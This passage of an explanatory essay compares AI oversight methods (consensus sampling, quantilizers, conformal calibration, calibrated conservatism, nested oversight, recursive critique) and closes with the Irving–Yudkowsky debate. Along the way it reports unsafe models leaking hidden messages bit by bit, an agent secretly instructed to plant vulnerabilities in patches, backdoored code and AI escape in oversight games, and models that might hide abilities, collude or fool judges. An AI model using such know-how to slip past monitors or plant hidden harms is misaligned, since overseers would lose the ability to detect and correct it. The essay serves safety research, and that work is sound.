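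Hidden messages also add up across answers. The unsafe models can influence an answer only by affecting which of the R attempts succeeds, if any does, so they can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 2.6 bits when R = 5. A single answer therefore cannot leak a whole 67-bit card number, but after 26 answers the bound no longer rules this out.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), from December of that year, proposes a version that always returns something. If all R attempts fail, it goes back to the rejected outputs. It shortlists those that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them, and returns the one with the highest total probability from the n − s models that favour it most, where n is the number of models. The bound on risk becomes

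R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper argues that the second term is negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks quickly as R grows. But it shrinks quickly only if Z isn't small, and Z is small exactly when consensus sampling abstains a lot. With the 1,000 phrasing choices, the fallback would supply more than 99% of the answers, and nothing limits ρ.

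Even in the three-model example, where overlap is high, the fallback raises the overall risk from 0.2% to about 2%, four times the original bound. It returns U whenever at most one of the five rejected outputs was A or B, because model 3 gives U a probability of 1 and no model gives A or B a probability that high. This happens in about a third of the cases that reach the fallback.

In the paper's own results, when fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the variant had a "safe rate" of 83%, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of all runs that return an answer from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it, and consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs. Subtracting the 20% and the 72% from 100% leaves about 8% of runs in which consensus sampling returned an answer from an unsafe model, compared with 17% for the variant. When the unsafe models colluded,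 the figures were 16% and 32%. The variant is more useful if any answer is better than none, but it lacks the protection that abstention provided. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* measures only which model an answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful.

### Quantilizers

A developer with only one trusted generator can limit how strongly the selector favours high scores. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a **quantilizer**, which ranks the generator's possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the generator alone when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

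Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of outputs (q = 0.1) makes each of them at most ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. In the worst case, every harmful output is in that tenth, and the expected harm is multiplied by 1/q = 10. This limit holds however wrong the scores are. If the shop's generator writes a leaky patch once in 10,000 attempts, this quantilizer returns one at most once in 1,000.

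Best-of-10 also makes any output at most ten times as likely, but the quantilizer gets a higher average score under the same limit. If scores follow a bell curve, sampling from the top tenth gives an average score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. No other rule with this limit can get a higher average score than the quantilizer, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

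With 1,000 candidates, picking at random from the top 100 keeps the limit at 10, while best-of-1,000 raises it to 1,000. In the earlier overoptimisation example, where one candidate in 1,000 was a top-scoring exploit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return an exploit 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is unreliable. The agent picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least δ. If 5 of 100 such states are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, the agent's average true reward in them is at least 0.95δ. An agent that maximizes observed reward may instead stay in a corrupt state permanently. The full guarantee is weak, because the randomizing agent may spend little of its time in high-reward states.

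The main difficulty is finding a generator to trust. One candidate is a model that imitates people. *When to use quantilization* suggests that people may forget to penalise some failures when scoring outputs, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves. Imitation is less reassuring for tasks that people do badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also objects that nobody knows how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve results while a hidden risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. There is also no particular reason to expect that the systems a quantilizer builds or modifies will be quantilizers too.

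MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. A harmful plan might need three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the generator, so the whole plan has a probability of 1 in a billion. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 can make each step 10 times as likely and the whole plan 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans would limit the plan's increase to a factor of 10, but the developer would have to score whole plans in advance.

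### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Consensus sampling and quantilizers bound how much selection can multiply an existing risk. **Conformal calibration** and related statistical methods measure the error rate instead. A verifier scores examples that people have already marked right or wrong, and the method searches for a cutoff score above which few of the accepted examples are wrong. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is, but it does assume that future outputs come from the same process as the examples.

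*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies a typical guarantee of this kind. The developer sets a maximum error rate α and a failure probability δ. The method tries up to G thresholds, computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among outputs scoring above each one, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most α. If no threshold passes, it accepts nothing. In at least 1 − δ of calibrations, the true error rate among accepted outputs is at most α.

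Even if the examples above the threshold contain no errors at all, there must be at least

ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

of them. For α = δ = 10% and 20 thresholds, this is 51. The number grows quickly for rare harms. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one accepted output in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who tests a single threshold needs about 2,300 accepted examples, all of them harmless. For one in a million, it takes 2.3 million. Calibration alone therefore can't certify that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

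The guarantee can also mislead when the method rarely finds a threshold. A calibration that accepts nothing counts as a success because it makes no errors. If δ is 10% and the method finds a threshold in only 10% of calibrations, every threshold it finds could let through too many errors and the guarantee would still hold. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method found a threshold 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those thresholds let through too many errors, though usually not by much.

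This problem arose in practice when Balaji used seven small open models, with 67 to 158 labelled grade-school mathematics problems for each. When α was set a quarter below a model's ordinary error rate, the standard method accepted an average of 5% of solutions. Balaji's improved method, which fixes its thresholds in advance and starts testing at a size where certification is possible, accepted 16%.

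A better signal would help more solutions pass. *Unanimously Wrong* sets its threshold based on how a group of medical models reached agreement. When shown counter-evidence, the models abandoned a wrong consensus 14 to 27% of the time and a correct one only 3 to 6% of the time. This difference can help detect shared errors, which agreement alone doesn't reveal, but the models still kept most of their wrong answers.

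### Calibration and best-of-n

The guarantee assumes that a calibrated verifier will score outputs like the ordinary ones used to set its threshold. Developers usually want to use the verifier to choose among candidates, which breaks this assumption because the outputs picked for their high scores include many that the verifier has overrated.

Balaji tested this with two models and up to 32 candidates per problem. The table shows the error rate among accepted solutions as a multiple of the target, for two verifier signals. One is the model's confidence in its own words, and the other is a probe that reads its internal activity:

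| Model and signal | 1 candidate | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For Qwen3-4B, the target error rate was 10%, but about 15% of the solutions accepted with the probe were wrong. These figures come from only the 3% to 14% of calibrations that found a threshold. Most calibrations accepted nothing, so the share of all calibrations that exceeded the target stayed below δ. A developer who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

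Calibrating on outputs that best-of-n has already selected makes the guarantee valid again, but at n = 32 the method accepted 0.5% of solutions or fewer in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, coverage rose from 9% to 22% because best-of-n had made the selected solutions more accurate. This calibration therefore works when the verifier's highest scores are trustworthy. When they aren't, it mostly serves to reveal the problem.

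Changing the task has a similar effect. When Balaji applied the mathematics thresholds to other kinds of questions, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

### Agents that act in sequence

An agent takes many actions, each of which changes what it faces next, so a threshold set in advance may soon be out of date. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the level of caution as the agent works. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. One of them must be a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Weaker overseers also score every action, and each action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

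utility − λ × penalty.

After each action the system learns the loss, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and changes λ by η × (loss − α). Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α = 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Once λ passes some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent always takes the fallback, so λ can't keep rising. This limits how far harmful actions can run ahead of the target. After t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

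α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting value. The second term disappears over time. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers built on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files:

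| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but this is little evidence of the reviewers' skill. The controller was told after every choice whether the chosen patch was compromised, so it would push the rate towards the target even with poor reviewers. The number of issues solved is a better measure of their skill, and at a 5% target it was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with always taking the minimal patch. The results were better in a text adventure game that labels unethical actions. With a target of 15%, the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight, and its violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%.

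In practice, the controller would not learn of a hidden vulnerability right after the merge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* shows that delayed or noisy feedback weakens the bound only slightly, but harm that nobody ever discovers doesn't count as a loss. The controller also becomes more cautious only after it observes harm, which the paper acknowledges makes it poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

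### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What has to be true | What it promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | At least s of the k models are very unlikely to cause harm, and all the models' probabilities are available | Risk per answer is at most R times the average of the s safest models | Frequent abstention when safe models word things differently |
| Quantilizer | The generator is very unlikely to cause harm by itself | Expected harm per decision is at most 1/q times the generator's | Less improvement in quality than stronger selection could bring |
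| Conformal calibration | Labelled examples resemble the outputs that the verifier will judge | Error rate among accepted outputs is at most α in at least 1 − δ of calibrations | Many labels, and few accepted outputs when the target is strict |
| Calibrated conservatism for agents | A harmless fallback exists, and the system finds out when an action did harm | Long-run rate of harm is at most about α | Some harm along the way, and less work done |

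The last two methods need people or programs to recognise harm, either in the labelled examples or after the fact. They suit mistakes that are fairly common and eventually discovered, such as wrong answers or bugs that customers report. They provide no guarantee against a hidden message or a vulnerability that nobody finds, because it would be labelled harmless.

Consensus sampling and quantilizers protect against hidden harms only when the models they draw on were already safe. Developers can't establish that safety by inspecting outputs, because the harms are hidden, so they need other grounds for trusting the models, such as control over how they were trained. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the rate of harm at most tenfold. If that trust is justified and the generator plants a vulnerability in one in a billion patches, the quantilizer would do so in at most one in 100 million. If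 the generator's true rate is one in 20, the same quantilizer could plant one in half of its patches and still satisfy its bound.

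## How much more capable can the overseen system be than its overseer?

Consensus sampling and quantilizers need models that developers already trust. To get a more capable model that they can also trust, developers could have a trusted weak model oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Whether this works depends on how quickly oversight fails as the **capability gap**, the difference in ability between a system and its overseer, grows.

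### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another. Each model got a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

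1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard wins 50% of the time against an equally rated Houdini, 24% if the Guard is rated 200 points lower, and 9% if the Guard is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as a rough measure. They expected skill in a role to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays as well as possible. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

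They tested four games that resemble oversight. The last column estimates how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's:

| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find a secret killer among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
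| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters assigned opposite answers | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden behaviour that the Houdini added to a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping systems hardly do | 9.4% |

These percentages are very uncertain. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers observed. A judge who guessed at random would score 50% in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others.

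The backdoor estimate may be too pessimistic. More capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This improvement must level off once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, yet the estimate is based on the assumption that the model's rating keeps rising. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread over several files.

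Wargames is the least realistic of the four games. Another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI system had escaped, so the game tests how well a model can describe an escape. In all four, the Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

The trends are probably more useful than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more than its opponent from greater ability. By that standard, debate looks promising and code review looks worrying. But the debate results come from only 20 questions in each of four datasets, and in one dataset neither role improved much.

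### Nested oversight

In **nested oversight**, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If each has a 90% chance, five steps succeed with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%.

To have a 95% chance of succeeding at all five, each step would need a success rate of about 99%.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps fail independently. The chance for the whole chain is 90% if the same blind spot causes every failure, since the steps then succeed or fail together, and 50% if the failures never coincide. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or cancel.

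The 90% may also not hold at every step. Researchers would normally measure it with an overseer they have good reason to trust, but later overseers might have small flaws that earlier checks missed. If the chance of success fell by 5 percentage points at each step, from 90% to 70%, the whole chain would succeed only 32% of the time.

Shorter steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The table uses the researchers' formula to show the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The first column is the Guard's advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability:

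| Guard's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 600 points | 24% | 58% | 68% | 65% |

Dividing the capability gap into steps helps only if the game favours the overseer, called the Guard. If the Guard has no advantage, it is more likely to lose than win at every step, and extra steps make the result worse. If it has a large advantage, four steps work much better than one, but eight are slightly worse than four.

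Even the best figure in the table is far below the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that the US requires nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. They also point out that the risk accumulates if developers repeat the process. If a company repeated it once a year with a 10% chance of permanently losing control each time, its chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about 6.6 years, or after 69 years if the yearly chance were 1%.

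Experiments provide some support for single steps. Weak critics can help train stronger models when the right answers are known, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But neither experiment used the improved model to oversee a still stronger one, so they don't show how errors build up along a chain.

### Judging a critique of a critique

Another idea is to keep the same overseer and make its job easier. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) proposes that judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer, and that judging a critique of that critique is easier still.

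In the online shop, the critic wrongly claimed that patch B crashes on an empty order. A second critic could reply that it submitted an empty order and nothing crashed. The developer could then find out which critic is right by running one test, without studying the patch.

The researchers first tested this with people at every level. They recruited 32 graduates and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks:

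1. People answer the question and show their reasoning.
2. Another person reads two of these answers, criticises them and gives their own answer.
3. Another person reads the two answers and two such critiques, and gives a final answer.

People at the third level have the benefit of four earlier attempts, so they ought to do better even if judging critiques isn't any easier. The researchers therefore compared them with majority votes that took about the same total effort, such as a vote of five people who each answered the question directly. The last column gives the better of the votes they tried:

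| Percentage of answers correct | Answering directly | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Best vote for similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but voting also produced most of the gain. Judging critiques beat the best vote by between 0 and 4 points. On the two tasks with a further level, the margin there was 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. The differences consistently favored judging critiques, but one question is worth 1.6 points, so they amount to two or three questions at most.

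People were also more confident when judging critiques than when answering directly. In mathematics, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5. Time per person fell on four of the five tasks, most in Chinese reading, from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. In mathematics it rose slightly, from 14.6 minutes to 15.5. There is reasonable evidence that judging critiques takes people less time, and weaker evidence that it makes the final answer more accurate than spending the same effort on votes.

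### When AI systems write the critiques

For oversight, the important case is people judging a model that is better at the task than they are. Wen and colleagues tested this on harder mathematics and English questions, using two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models wrote the answers and all the critiques, and people judged only the last level:

| Percentage of answers correct | Model alone | People alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
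|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who saw the model's work usually did better than people or the model alone. This is encouraging because they couldn't have beaten the model by simply accepting its first answer. However, the biggest gain over people working alone came from seeing the model's answers. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The researchers didn't compare these results with voting that took the same effort, so it isn't clear whether the extra levels were worthwhile.

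Confidence was a poor guide to these changes. In mathematics with the larger model, people's confidence rose from 2.2 when they worked alone to 3.6 when they judged critiques. It was still 3.5 at the next level, although accuracy had dropped by almost 5 points. Time per question stayed between about 21 and 25 minutes over the same levels.

When AI systems did all the judging, extra levels of critique brought little or no benefit in most cases. Qwen2.5-14B was one of the better models. On difficult mathematics questions, its accuracy rose from 31.7% for first answers to 35.9% after three levels of critique. The table shows how often it reached the right answer at each level, depending on the two answers or critiques it was given:

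| Inputs | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Recursive critique did not seem to make judging easier for this model, which stayed close to chance at choosing between a right input and a wrong one. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never reached a right answer, so an error they shared usually persisted through every later level.

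These were small models from 2024 that had not been trained to judge critiques. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, which was trained to do so, suggests that models can become much better at it. But no one has yet tested recursive critique against models that deliberately write misleading critiques, which is the case that matters most for a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

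Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, disagree about whether such methods could work for superintelligent systems. They debated the question for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expects current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

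In a June 2026 interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, however, Irving said that AI companies' plans might succeed but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, models will increasingly determine the feedback used to train their successors. Irving is now chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on this problem.

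The best argument that a person can oversee a much more capable AI system is that, in a debate, each system faces an opponent as capable as itself. The gap between the systems and the human judge may therefore not be the one that matters. Both systems could become much more capable without making the judge's task harder, as long as the opponent can still narrow the dispute to something a person can check.

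This argument has several conditions. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, list four things that would together solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a system for what its developers actually want:

- debate itself
- guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviour, so that a system can't keep a better strategy out of sight
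- a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose errors nobody can locate
- good human input

Hilton and colleagues describe this as part of the alignment problem for superintelligence, because a system can receive the right rewards and still learn the wrong goals. Prover-estimator debate only partly meets the third condition, because it works only for stable arguments.

Researchers could test Irving's position by keeping the judge fixed and making both debaters stronger, on questions with known answers. If trained debaters increasingly won with false answers because equally strong opponents couldn't expose the flaw to the judge, that would be strong evidence against his position. Engels and colleagues found no such trend, but they tested only a small range of ability, and their debaters weren't trained for the task. Irving has written that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight have been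 too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of such arguments in those experiments is only weak evidence that they won't be a problem.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument, from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because a sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone before its developers could correct it. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do this, and he expects many methods that work on those systems to fail on stronger ones. He returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay on "irretrievability", which Shapira (2026) discusses in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

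In nested oversight, success rates at the lower steps may be weak evidence about the highest one. Ten successes with weak models don't establish a 90% chance of success with a model that could recognise the test, hide its abilities or persuade the judge. Yudkowsky also argues in the 2022 essay that people can't check a plan powerful enough to solve the problem, and that sufficiently intelligent systems set against each other would find a way to cooperate. If he is right about cooperation, the systems in a debate would not oppose each other as the method requires.

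The best evidence against Yudkowsky's view would be a method that kept working on the first attempt as the capability gap grew. Researchers would have to fix the method in advance, predict how well it would do on much stronger systems, and include systems trained to defeat it. Repeated success would be evidence that methods can carry over to stronger systems. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that none of those systems was capable of taking over, so the critical case remained untested. But if no result from a weaker system could change his estimate, his claim would be very hard to test before it was too late.

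Part of the disagreement depends on what the AI system is doing. The 2025 safety case by Hilton and colleagues covers work in which some errors are tolerable, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with a single irreversible error. A method that keeps a system honest on average could be good enough for that work but useless for preventing the error Yudkowsky is concerned with.
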